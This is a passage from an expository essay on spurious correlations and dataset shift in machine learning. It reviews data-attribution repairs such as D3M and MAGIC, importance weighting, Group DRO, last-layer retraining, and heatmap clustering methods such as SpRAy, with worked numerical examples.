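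A machine with eight graphics processors could train about 40,000 of the networks a day, so training 300,000 would take over a week, and larger networks would take far longer. A later method, TRAK, estimates the weights from the gradients of about 100 networks instead.

### Dropping examples that harm the worst group

The 95/90 example shows why deleting a few examples can be enough. When the features disagree, the logistic regression follows the background because only the background is right in 95 of the training photographs, and only the shape in 45. Deleting 51 of the 95 would make it follow the shape, raising its accuracy in deployment from 50% to 90%. Deleting 800 of the 855 photographs in which both features are right would not change which feature it follows. If the developer instead balanced the data by discarding photographs at random until the background agreed with the label only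 half the time, they would have to discard 900.

The influence formula can find the right photographs here. If the test cases are photographs with misleading backgrounds, each of the 95 raises the average test loss about 55 times as much as each of the 855.

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, turned this idea into a repair for neural networks. D3M needs a validation set in which someone has labelled the groups, but it doesn't need group labels for the much larger training set. It first uses TRAK to estimate how much each training example i raises or lowers the margin on each validation example, then averages these effects within each group g to get τ(g)ᵢ. Each training example receives the score

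Aᵢ = Σ exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ exp(ℓ_g)

where both sums run over the groups and ℓ_g is the model's loss on group g. Groups with higher losses therefore count for more. D3M drops every example with a negative score and retrains the model.

If two groups have losses of 1.5 and 0.2, their weights are about 0.79 and 0.21. A training example that lowers the margin by 0.01 in the higher-loss group and raises it by 0.02 in the other has a score of about −0.004, so D3M drops it. If the groups had equal weights, the example's score would be positive.

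Jain and colleagues tested D3M on Waterbirds and on two CelebA tasks where gender is a spurious cue for hair colour or age. The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Equal groups" means randomly discarding examples until all groups are the same size.

| Method | Group labels needed | Hair colour | Age | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | None | 45.9% | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| **Equal groups** | Training set | 88.3% | 68.5% | 85.5% |
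| **D3M** | Validation set | 90.0% | 75.6% | 87.2% |
| **Auto-D3M** | None | 83.8% | 76.0% | 81.0% |

On the age task, D3M removed only about 10,000 of the 50,000 training photographs, whereas making the groups equal in size would have removed 30,000. The average of the four group accuracies also rose, from 78.0% to 81.1%, so any losses in the other groups were smaller than the worst group's gain.

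The examples with the worst scores often fell into a few categories, such as young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows. Many of their labels were wrong. For instance, a young person labelled grey-haired might be platinum blond. Some of D3M's improvement may therefore come from removing wrong labels rather than from weakening the link between gender and age. When the researchers deleted the five worst categories entirely, worst-group accuracy rose to 68.4%. This was lower than with D3M's own selection, but a person could understand and question the rule for choosing which examples to delete.

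Unlike the 2016 proposal, D3M doesn't require anyone to look at what it removes. It relies on human judgement for the group labels instead, and whoever supplies them must already know the cue.

Auto-D3M tries to remove this requirement. It assumes that a neglected group of validation examples depends on different training examples from the rest. Within each class, it lists the training examples' effects on each validation example and finds the direction in which these lists vary most (their top principal component). It treats the examples at one end of that direction as a group and then applies D3M. No method can guarantee success here, because any imperfect classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero if its mistakes form a group. Auto-D3M works to the extent that the groups people care about stand out in the training effects.

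Jain and colleagues also applied D3M to ImageNet, where nobody had deliberately added a cue. The patterns it found included images of fish with and without a person, and of cooked and uncooked cauliflowers. People then labelled these groups so that the researchers could compare the two versions of D3M.

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | D3M | Auto-D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red wolf** | 22.6% | 52.4% | 39.3% |
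| **Tench (a fish)** | 78.1% | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| **Cauliflower** | 63.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% |
| **Strawberry** | 35.6% | 51.9% | 50.5% |

Overall ImageNet accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points in every case. The figures for each group are imprecise because each class had only 50 test images to divide between the groups. They are still better evidence for the approach than results on a planted cue, since the method had to find the groups as well as repair the model.

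### Pruning the few examples that teach a cue

More recent work suggests that the pattern in the 95/90 example also occurs in neural networks. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) drew a line through 100 CIFAR-10 training images of one class (0.2% of the training set), then drew the same line on test images of another class. The trained network almost never confused the classes when the 100 training images were the easiest to recognise, but it misclassified nearly all of the test images with the line when the training images were the hardest. The network initially learned the cue in both cases, but stopped relying on it when the images were easy enough for the real features to explain the labels.

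Their next experiment used a CelebA task in which some of the men in the training set wore glasses but none of the women did. The trained network often mistook women with glasses for men. Removing the hardest 10% of the photographs of men with glasses, which made up 1% of the training set, greatly improved its accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest 97% of the photographs of men with glasses did not help.

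To use this as a repair, a developer has to find the hard examples that contain the cue. Mulchandani and Kim found that this is simple when the cue is fairly weak, because a weak cue hardly affects how difficult an example is. Pruning the hardest examples of each class then removes the hard examples that contain the cue, even if nobody knows what the cue is. When the cue is strong, such as the background in Waterbirds, most examples that contain it are easy for the network. The hardest examples are then mainly those without the cue, like waterbirds on land, and removing them would make the problem worse.

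Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels when the cue was strong, and pruned hard examples only from the groups with the cue. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MultiNLI, a language task where words like "not" are a spurious cue for contradiction, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, avoided using group labels by measuring two kinds of difficulty for each training example. They first trained a network in which training focused on the examples that were already easy for it, so that it learned mainly the spurious cue. They then trained a second network to learn what the first had missed, and recorded each example's loss in both. They used these losses to select a tenth of the Waterbirds training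 set, about 480 images. A standard network trained on that selection had a worst-group accuracy 11.33% higher than one trained on the full set.

Pruning a dataset does not automatically make it cleaner, and pruning for other reasons can be harmful. Developers often prune data to save computing time, and Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing algorithms for this can produce highly biased classifiers.

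Retraining the model from scratch is also important. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* tested alternatives that need less computation on networks that had learned a rare cue.

In this 2022 paper, researchers removed the examples that contained the cue and trained the networks for as many more rounds as the original training had taken. They also tried adjusting the parameters using an influence estimate for the whole group of examples. On all three datasets, the networks relied on the cue about as much as before.

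### How accurate the scores are

The most common objection to influence functions is that their estimates are unreliable for deep networks. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neither is usually true of a neural network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared the estimates with the results of retraining. For handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.95 in a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.24 in ResNet-50. It also depended on the test image and on settings such as weight decay, which keeps parameters small. On ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images tried.

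The hospital and spam experiments both used logistic regression, for which the estimates are accurate, so this objection does not undermine them. But that choice of model also makes them weak evidence about large networks.

Some of the disagreement may come from the retraining. Basu and colleagues doubted that removing one of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs could change a network measurably. When they trained their network a little longer on all the photographs, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, enough to hide the effect of a single example. They suggested measuring the influence of groups of examples instead. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues returned to the earlier experiments because the cause of the fragility was still unclear, and examined how researchers validate the estimates.

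Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions accurately estimate how the existing network would adjust to removing an example while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. Leave-one-out retraining instead starts again from random parameters. Bae and colleagues found that this difference accounted for most of the mismatch between the two methods, and that the remaining errors were at least ten times smaller for most networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Steering by Influence* (2026) have since adopted this interpretation.

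This reply is more convincing for diagnosis than for repair. A developer can still use the adjusted network to find influential or mislabelled examples. But a developer who plans to delete examples and retrain from scratch wants to know what that retraining will do, and the estimates predict this poorly.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) addresses that question. Its method fixes all the random choices in training, then works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how the test loss responds to each example's weight. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training examples and compared the predicted losses with those of models retrained without them. For a small image classifier, the correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better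 than guessing.

MAGIC requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in the examples' weights has a small and regular effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, though developers can often modify them. MAGIC also needs a separate pass through the whole training process for each prediction. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influences on many predictions from fewer passes, each of which measures a weighted combination of predictions.

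D3M's score is based on a weighted combination of predictions, so in principle a single pass could replace its approximate scores with exact ones. But the predictions may be less accurate for deletions like D3M's. D3M deleted about a fifth of the age dataset and chose the examples deliberately, while Ilyas and Engstrom tested random deletions of 1%. Koh and Liang had already warned that influence functions describe small changes and that the effect of a whole subpopulation was an open question. D3M's accuracy results don't depend on the answer, because they were measured on retrained models.

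### Starting from a failure

Even with better estimates, someone still needs to know which predictions are wrong. In the 95/90 example, the model minimises the average loss on data with the same proportions as the held-out photographs. The average gradient on those photographs is therefore zero, so every training example has an estimated influence of zero on the average held-out loss. The scores become useful only when someone picks out the photographs with misleading backgrounds.

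A developer can often start with a complaint. If a doctor sees the hospital model fail on one child, the developer can use influence scores to trace the error to the four children in the training data, even if the doctor doesn't know why the model failed. This is an advantage over methods that require someone to name the cue first. However, somebody still has to notice the failure, and people may struggle to recognise a cue from a ranked list of training examples.

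Some methods avoid this requirement in particular cases. An email's influence on its own loss can expose a wrong label, and pruning the hardest examples can reduce a model's reliance on a subtle cue that nobody has identified. Auto-D3M doesn't need group labels, but its validation set must contain enough examples without the cue to form a recognisable group. If every wolf in the training and validation photographs stood in snow, there would be no such group.

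Deleting training photographs would not repair the husky classifier either, because snow would still separate the wolves from the huskies in whatever photographs remained. At most, attribution could help a developer trace a misclassified husky back to the photographs of wolves in snow. The developer would then have to find new photographs of wolves without snow.

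## The case for diagnosing and correcting the shift without explaining the model

Dataset shift is a difference between two sets of data, whereas heatmaps and influence scores describe a model. A developer who can compare the two sets directly may be able to measure the shift and correct for it without knowing why the model made any particular prediction. For example, a single multiplication corrected the predictions of the diagnostic test from the clinic with few ill patients.

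The statistical approach also avoids the risk that an explanation is inaccurate or that its reader misjudges it. But it needs either data from deployment or labels that divide the training data into groups.

### Importance weighting

Suppose a model makes diagnoses at two hospitals. It is wrong for 5% of patients at hospital A and 30% at hospital B. In the training data, 90% of patients come from A, so the overall error rate is 7.5%. In use, half the patients come from each hospital, so the overall error rate is 17.5%. The error rate at each hospital is unchanged, but the overall rate is higher because a larger share of patients come from B.

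A developer who knows the new mix can work out the second figure from the old data. Importance weighting multiplies each example by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in training:

w(x) = P_deploy(x) / P_train(x)

With 1,000 held-out patients in the training proportions, the calculation is:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
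| **Errors** | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| **Weight** | 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | |
| **Weighted errors** | 25 | 150 | 175 |

The weighted error is 175 out of 1,000, or 17.5%. Weighting works because multiplying P_train(x) by the weight gives P_deploy(x), so a weighted average over the old patients equals an ordinary average over the new ones. *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) proved that weighted validation gives an almost unbiased estimate of the error under covariate shift, for any model or loss function. Weighted validation needs no labels from deployment.

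But the estimate is less precise than an ordinary one. Thirty patients account for 150 of the 175 weighted errors, and one more mistake at hospital B would raise the estimate by half a percentage point.

Developers can also put the weights in the loss function, so that training concentrates on the examples that will be common in use. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that, with enough data, the ratio above is the best weight if the model is too simple to match the true relation between input and label everywhere. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. If the model can match the true relation, equal weights are best. With a moderate amount of data, the best weights lie between these two.

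One compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. At a power of one half, a patient from hospital B counts three times as much as one from A, instead of nine times. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller fitted straight lines to a curve, using training inputs centred on 1 and test inputs centred on 2. When they chose the power by ordinary validation, the average test error was 0.356. With weighted validation it was 0.077, and the best possible choices would have given 0.069.

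### Estimating the weights and detecting a shift

Patients have many features besides their hospital, and estimating the probability of every combination is difficult. The weights require only the ratio between the training and deployment distributions, which an ordinary classifier can estimate. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, called it naive to estimate the two distributions separately and then divide.

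The developer mixes 1,000 training patients with 1,000 unlabelled patients from deployment and trains a domain classifier to tell which set each patient came from. Hospital A has 500 patients in the deployment set and 900 in the training set, so the odds that a patient from A belongs to the deployment set are 5/9. For hospital B, the odds are 500 to 100, or 5. These odds equal the earlier weights.

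The domain classifier can also detect a shift. If it does no better than guessing on new examples, it has detected no difference between the inputs. Here it would be right 70% of the time by assigning A's patients to training and B's to deployment. Sometimes a count is enough. If 10 of the first 20 patients in use come from hospital B, the developer can be almost certain that the mix has changed, because with the training mix, 10 or more would come from B less than once in 100,000 times.

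A detected shift may be harmless, though. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, point out that many shifts don't affect a particular model's performance and some improve it. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the effect of a change in the mix of groups depends on how far the mix moves, how much the groups' errors differ, and whether the mix moves towards the groups with higher errors. With two hospitals, the rise in error is the increase in B's share multiplied by the difference in error rates, 0.4 × 25 = 10 percentage points. If the model were equally accurate at both hospitals, the same change would not raise its error.

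### Where weighting fails

Weighting can't help with inputs that are missing from the training data. If half the patients the model is used on came from a new hospital C, there would be no training patients from C to count more heavily, and the formula would divide by zero. The husky classifier has the same problem, because some of its groups have no training images.

Concept shift also makes the weighted estimate inaccurate. Suppose the error at hospital B rises from 30% to 40% because the same test results now mean something different there. The true error in use is then 22.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 17.5% because the weights depend only on the inputs.

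In deep networks, weighting the training loss may have little effect even under pure covariate or label shift. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weighting changed predictions early on, but after enough training the weighted networks were mostly indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Networks with different class weights agreed about as often as networks with different random seeds.

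A weight multiplies the penalty for getting an example wrong. Once a network has learned every training example, the penalties are close to zero, so multiplying them by five changes little. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, which keeps the parameters small, restored some of the weights' effect. They were uneasy about this remedy because the weights' influence then depends on a setting unrelated to the shift. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a mathematical account of this problem. It matters less when weights are used only to measure error on held-out data, where the network still makes mistakes.

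### Splitting a drop in performance

With some labelled examples from deployment, a developer can estimate how much of a rise in error comes from the change in inputs and how much from concept shift. In the extended hospital example, the error rises by 15 percentage points, from 7.5% to 22.5%. The change in the mix of patients accounts for 10 points, and higher error on the same kinds of patients at hospital B accounts for the other 5.

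This split depends on the order of the two changes. If B's error had risen while B still supplied 10% of patients, that rise would have added 1 point, and the change in the mix would then have added 14. Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each change's contribution over all possible orders.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach. The error on an input can only be compared before and after the shift if both datasets contain inputs like it. They therefore measure concept shift on a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

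s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Here p and q are the probabilities in training and deployment. In the example, about 79% of the shared distribution is from hospital A and 21% from B. Moving from the training patients to the shared distribution raises the error from 7.5% to 10.1%. Switching to the new error rates, which is the concept shift, raises it to 12.2%. Moving from the shared distribution to the deployment patients raises it to 22.5%.

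| Method | Change in inputs | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Change the mix first** | 10 points | 5 points |
| **Change the error rates first** | 14 points | 1 point |
| **Zhang and colleagues** | 12 points | 3 points |
| **Cai and colleagues** | 12.9 points | 2.1 points |

All four rows add up to 15, and all are correct. But a developer deciding whether to fix the new problem at hospital B should use the first row, because returning B's error to 30% would lower the overall error by 5 points with the current mix of patients.

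Cai and colleagues' decomposition is most useful for choosing between repairs. They demonstrated this with random forests that used US census data to predict whether a person had a job.

| Cause of the shift | Main source of the drop | Repair | Accuracy in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, without data on education** | Concept shift | Add education as a feature | 61% → 70% |
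| **Trained only on people up to 25** | Inputs rare or absent in training | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| **Trained on too many people up to 25** | Change in the frequency of familiar inputs | Reweight the training data | 69% → 80% |

Reweighting is much cheaper than a new survey, so knowing when it will be enough is valuable. But the researchers had created these shifts themselves. In the Maryland case, the decomposition suggested concept shift but didn't identify education as the missing feature, so an analyst would have had to think of it. In the case of the model trained only on young people, the researchers found the cause by checking which features the domain classifier relied on most, and age ranked first. That is also an explanation, but of the difference between the datasets rather than the model's predictions about employment.

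The decomposition can also show why a repair failed. Cai and colleagues examined a domain-adversarial neural network, which learns features that make training and deployment images hard to tell apart. On satellite images from different years and regions, it did no better than a network trained the standard way. It reduced the loss from changed inputs, but the relation between its features and the labels was less stable, which cancelled the gain. Making two datasets look alike can be a mistake if their contents actually differ.

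Zhang and colleagues' method can divide a drop in performance among more causes, such as changes in patients' ages and in how vital signs vary with age. They tested a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, which was trained on data from hospitals in the US Midwest and used in the South. The change in age accounted for 29.5% of the increase in error, partly because the researchers had removed older patients from the training data. Adding older Midwestern patients reduced the drop in performance by 36.6% and worked better than retraining on the only Southern data they had, a sample of 250 patients.

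Their method requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. A change in the labels and a change in the inputs can cause the same drop in performance, and in general you can't tell from the data which one happened. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) removes the need for detailed causal knowledge and adds confidence intervals. Its method doesn't yet work directly on images or text, but developers could apply it to human-readable concepts extracted from them. In that case, even the statistical diagnosis would rely partly on explanations.

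### Preparing for any mix of groups

Weighting for a particular mix requires a forecast of the deployment data. Without one, a developer can train a model to do as well as possible on whichever group it handles worst. Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) chooses the parameters θ that minimise

max over groups g of the average loss in g

Sagawa and colleagues developed group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) for neural networks and introduced the Waterbirds dataset in the same paper. During training, group DRO repeatedly gives more weight to groups with high losses and updates the model using those weights.

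Suppose Group DRO produced a model with errors of 12% at hospital A and 14% at hospital B. With the training mix, its error would be 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the original model. With equal numbers of patients from each hospital, it would be 13%, compared with 17.5%. The new model is better whenever B supplies more than about 30% of the patients, and its error can't exceed 14% whatever the mix.

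*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) criticises Group DRO for treating groups as fixed and so overlooking shifts within them, such as a change in the kind of patient hospital B admits.

Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO could fail for the same reason as importance weighting. On CelebA, a network that classified almost every training photograph correctly had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on test photographs, with or without Group DRO. Group DRO helped once they kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by using a much stronger L2 penalty or stopping training early. They also made small groups count for more, because accuracy falls further between training and testing for small groups.

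The table compares worst-group accuracy after careful tuning. "Equal weighting" means sampling each group equally often.

| Dataset | Standard training | Equal weighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| **CelebA (hair colour)** | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| **MultiNLI** | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Much of the gain on the two image datasets came from weighting the groups equally. On MultiNLI, the language task, equal weighting did slightly worse than standard training because it overemphasized a rare group. Group DRO can avoid this, since its weights depend on how badly the model does on each group. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for standard training.

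### Using a first model's mistakes

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this requirement in *Just Train Twice*. Their method trains a standard model for a short time and lists the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples many times.

The mistakes stand in for group labels because a briefly trained model tends to learn the spurious cue first. On Waterbirds, the list of mistakes contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the list but only 1.2% of the training set. Replacing each listed image with a random one from the same group made almost no difference, so the method seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups rather than finding especially informative images.

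Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. But Liu and colleagues used validation images with group labels to choose the length of the first training run, the number of repetitions and other settings. When they instead chose the settings by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than standard training tuned with group labels.

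The validation set could be small, so labelling it took much less work than labelling the whole training set. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough to reach 86.9%, though with half as many the figure fell to 76.0%.

### Retraining the last layer

A network may have learned the right features but given them too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the same kind of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

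| Training images where background matches bird | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| **95%** | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| **100%** | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognise the birds when the background was removed. These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably taught them a lot about birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other datasets without ImageNet pretraining.

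Deep Feature Reweighting repairs a model by retraining only its last layer, which combines the network's features into a prediction. It uses a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. Retraining the last layer this way is logistic regression, so it takes minutes even for large ImageNet models.

In the 95/90 example, retraining on balanced data would lower the background's weight from 2.94 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 and leave the shape's weight unchanged, so accuracy in deployment would rise from 50% to 90%. Someone would have to balance the images by background but would not need to look at a heatmap.

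These results qualify Shah and colleagues' finding that networks can rely entirely on the simplest feature. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated a version of that experiment, the networks often still contained information about the complex feature they were ignoring. The exception was when the cue was perfectly reliable in training and far simpler than the real feature. In such cases, the last layer may have no better feature to use. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by training the new classifier on features from all the layers.

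Collecting a balanced dataset can be expensive, and it may be unnecessary. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average of the four group accuracies for a simplified model trained on many different mixes of the groups. The balanced mix scored 92.1%, and about a tenth of the mixes scored above 91.8%, including some that were far from balanced. The paper also derives a way to calculate which groups to add next. This would help a developer who can afford only a few hundred more photographs, provided they know what the groups are.

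### How much the special methods gain over standard training

The large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA don't carry over to every kind of shift. Delzer and Bender report that results on independent benchmarks have been mixed, and that standard training sometimes matches or beats the specialised methods. Cai and colleagues began their study of satellite images because earlier work had found that such methods brought no meaningful improvement on those images.

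One reason for the difference is that Waterbirds has a single known cue and a label for it, whereas satellite images from new regions and years can differ in many ways at once. A new method can also look much better or worse depending on how carefully its developers tuned the method it is compared with. Sagawa and colleagues' first networks with standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds, while Liu and colleagues' reached 72.6%.

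*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports significant gains on several benchmarks from penalising a network's internal use of spurious cues. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* reports better worst-group predictions both with and without group labels in training. Both results come from the methods' developers, and Delzer and Bender warn that such gains often depend on the experimental setup. In their 2026 comparison, which used little data and very strong cues, explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting.

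### Who identifies the groups?

The main objection to the statistical approach is that it assumes the hardest step, getting information about the shift, is already done. Importance weighting needs data from deployment, and Group DRO needs someone to define the groups first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that even their method requires a developer to be aware of the spurious cues, which may be difficult in practice. The problem remains in newer work such as *ProME* (2026), which trains without group labels but uses them in the validation set to choose between models.

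Choosing a model is even harder when a group has few validation examples. If the validation set contains only two wolves without snow, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that a lack of such examples made tuning unreliable.

Defenders can reply that the necessary information is often available. Hospitals record where a scan was taken and how old the patient is, and unlabelled inputs arrive as soon as a model is in use. Sagawa and colleagues point out that researchers have already described many important shifts in terms of known groups, such as laboratory batches and patient demographics. Their additional experiments suggest that Group DRO can work even when the groups are only roughly right. This reply is strongest for shifts between hospitals or years and weakest for cues that nobody thought to record, such as surgical ink.

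Another reply is to search for the groups automatically. *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) uses one network to divide a dataset into training and test parts and a second network to learn from the training part. The dividing network then moves correctly predicted examples out of the test part, leaving mainly the second network's mistakes. The process repeats with a newly trained second network each time. To prevent trivial solutions, the method keeps about three-quarters of the data in the training part and similar class proportions in both parts.

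If most polar bears in a dataset stand on snow, this process should assign the images of bears on grass to the test split. On MultiNLI, accuracy was 79.4% with a random split and 27.8% with the split the method found. Bao and Barzilay then used the splits as groups for Group DRO, which improved worst-group performance by an average of 23.4% over the best earlier methods when nobody had identified the cues for either training or validation.

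This is a substantial answer to the objection, although the method, like Auto-D3M, needs a dataset with some examples that lack the cue. The method also doesn't describe the test part it produces. Those examples might share a misleading background, or they might be blurred or wrongly labelled, and Group DRO would give them extra weight in either case. Someone has to look at the examples and work out what they have in common to tell the difference.

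## Can explanations reveal a flaw that nobody suspects?

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can usually test for it. With a hospital's tag on an X-ray, for example, they can check whether heatmaps highlight the tag, or paste it onto other X-rays and see whether the predictions change. A developer who suspects nothing has to choose which of thousands of explanations to read and then recognise the problem in one of them. If a cue appears in 1% of the images, ten heatmaps chosen at random have about a 90% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 heatmaps.

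The 2016 proposal depends on explanations helping with the harder task of finding a flaw that nobody suspects. A developer who already knew about the cue could balance the data or use Group DRO without reading any explanations. The husky study is only weak evidence that explanations can help with this task, because its cue was easy to see.

### Sorting heatmaps into clusters

Some of the best evidence that explanations can reveal unsuspected flaws comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two accurate classifiers trained on it. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising the patterns in an image. For a photograph of a horse, the network's heatmap highlighted the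 horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, which was distinctive of that class. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the older classifier's confidence that the image showed a horse, but hardly affected the network. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

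The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's score for a class and passes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, and R is a neuron's share of the score. If a neuron with a share of 3 received contributions of 4 and 2, it passes back 2 and 1. At the end, every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original score.

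Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. It makes a heatmap for every image of interest and shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size. Spectral clustering then links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. SpRAy estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links. If the heatmaps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. In real data the groups overlap, but a large gap between consecutive eigenvalues (an eigengap) still suggests well-separated groups. A person then looks at examples from each group.

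SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's horse photographs. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other signs of horse riding. In the remaining two, it relied on source tags, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. Delzer and Bender show the same kind of result in a simpler case. They coloured half of the zeros in a set of handwritten digits red, and the heatmaps for zeros formed one cluster for colour and another for shape.

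SpRAy also revealed a flaw in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the predictions. Nobody had planted or suspected this cue. Its discovery suggests that choosing which explanations to show matters as much as producing them.

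A person still has to interpret the clusters. Hurdles, for example, could be a spurious cue or reasonable evidence for a horse, depending on where someone will use the classifier. The heatmap must also show the cue as a recognisable pattern, which is easier for a tag in a corner than for a change in overall brightness.

### Markers and shoulders in COVID-19 X-rays

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models to see what the models had learned. Their first dataset followed common practice and combined 408 X-rays of COVID patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays without COVID from one US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources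 therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In their second dataset, both kinds of X-ray came from the region of Valencia in Spain.

Models trained on either dataset did well on held-out X-rays from the same dataset and much worse on the other. Those trained on the first lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Simpler models had the same problem. The researchers also considered concept shift as a possible cause, since some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs of disease. Counting only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted COVID did not close the gap.

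The drop showed that something was wrong, and the explanations suggested what it was. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's edges. The researchers also trained an image generator to make X-rays without COVID look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. It changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but also changed the markers and borders.

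DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suggestions by editing X-rays. When they swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID and one without, the model's odds of COVID fell by a factor of about 280 for the first and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. In another X-ray without COVID, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the odds about 700-fold. Both edits had significantly larger effects than swapping random patches of the same size.

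This is strong evidence that explanations can narrow a general suspicion to a specific fault that a developer can check. It is weaker evidence that they can reveal unsuspected faults, because the researchers were looking for shortcuts and Zech and colleagues had already reported that networks could use such markers. The position of the shoulders is a better example of a discovery.

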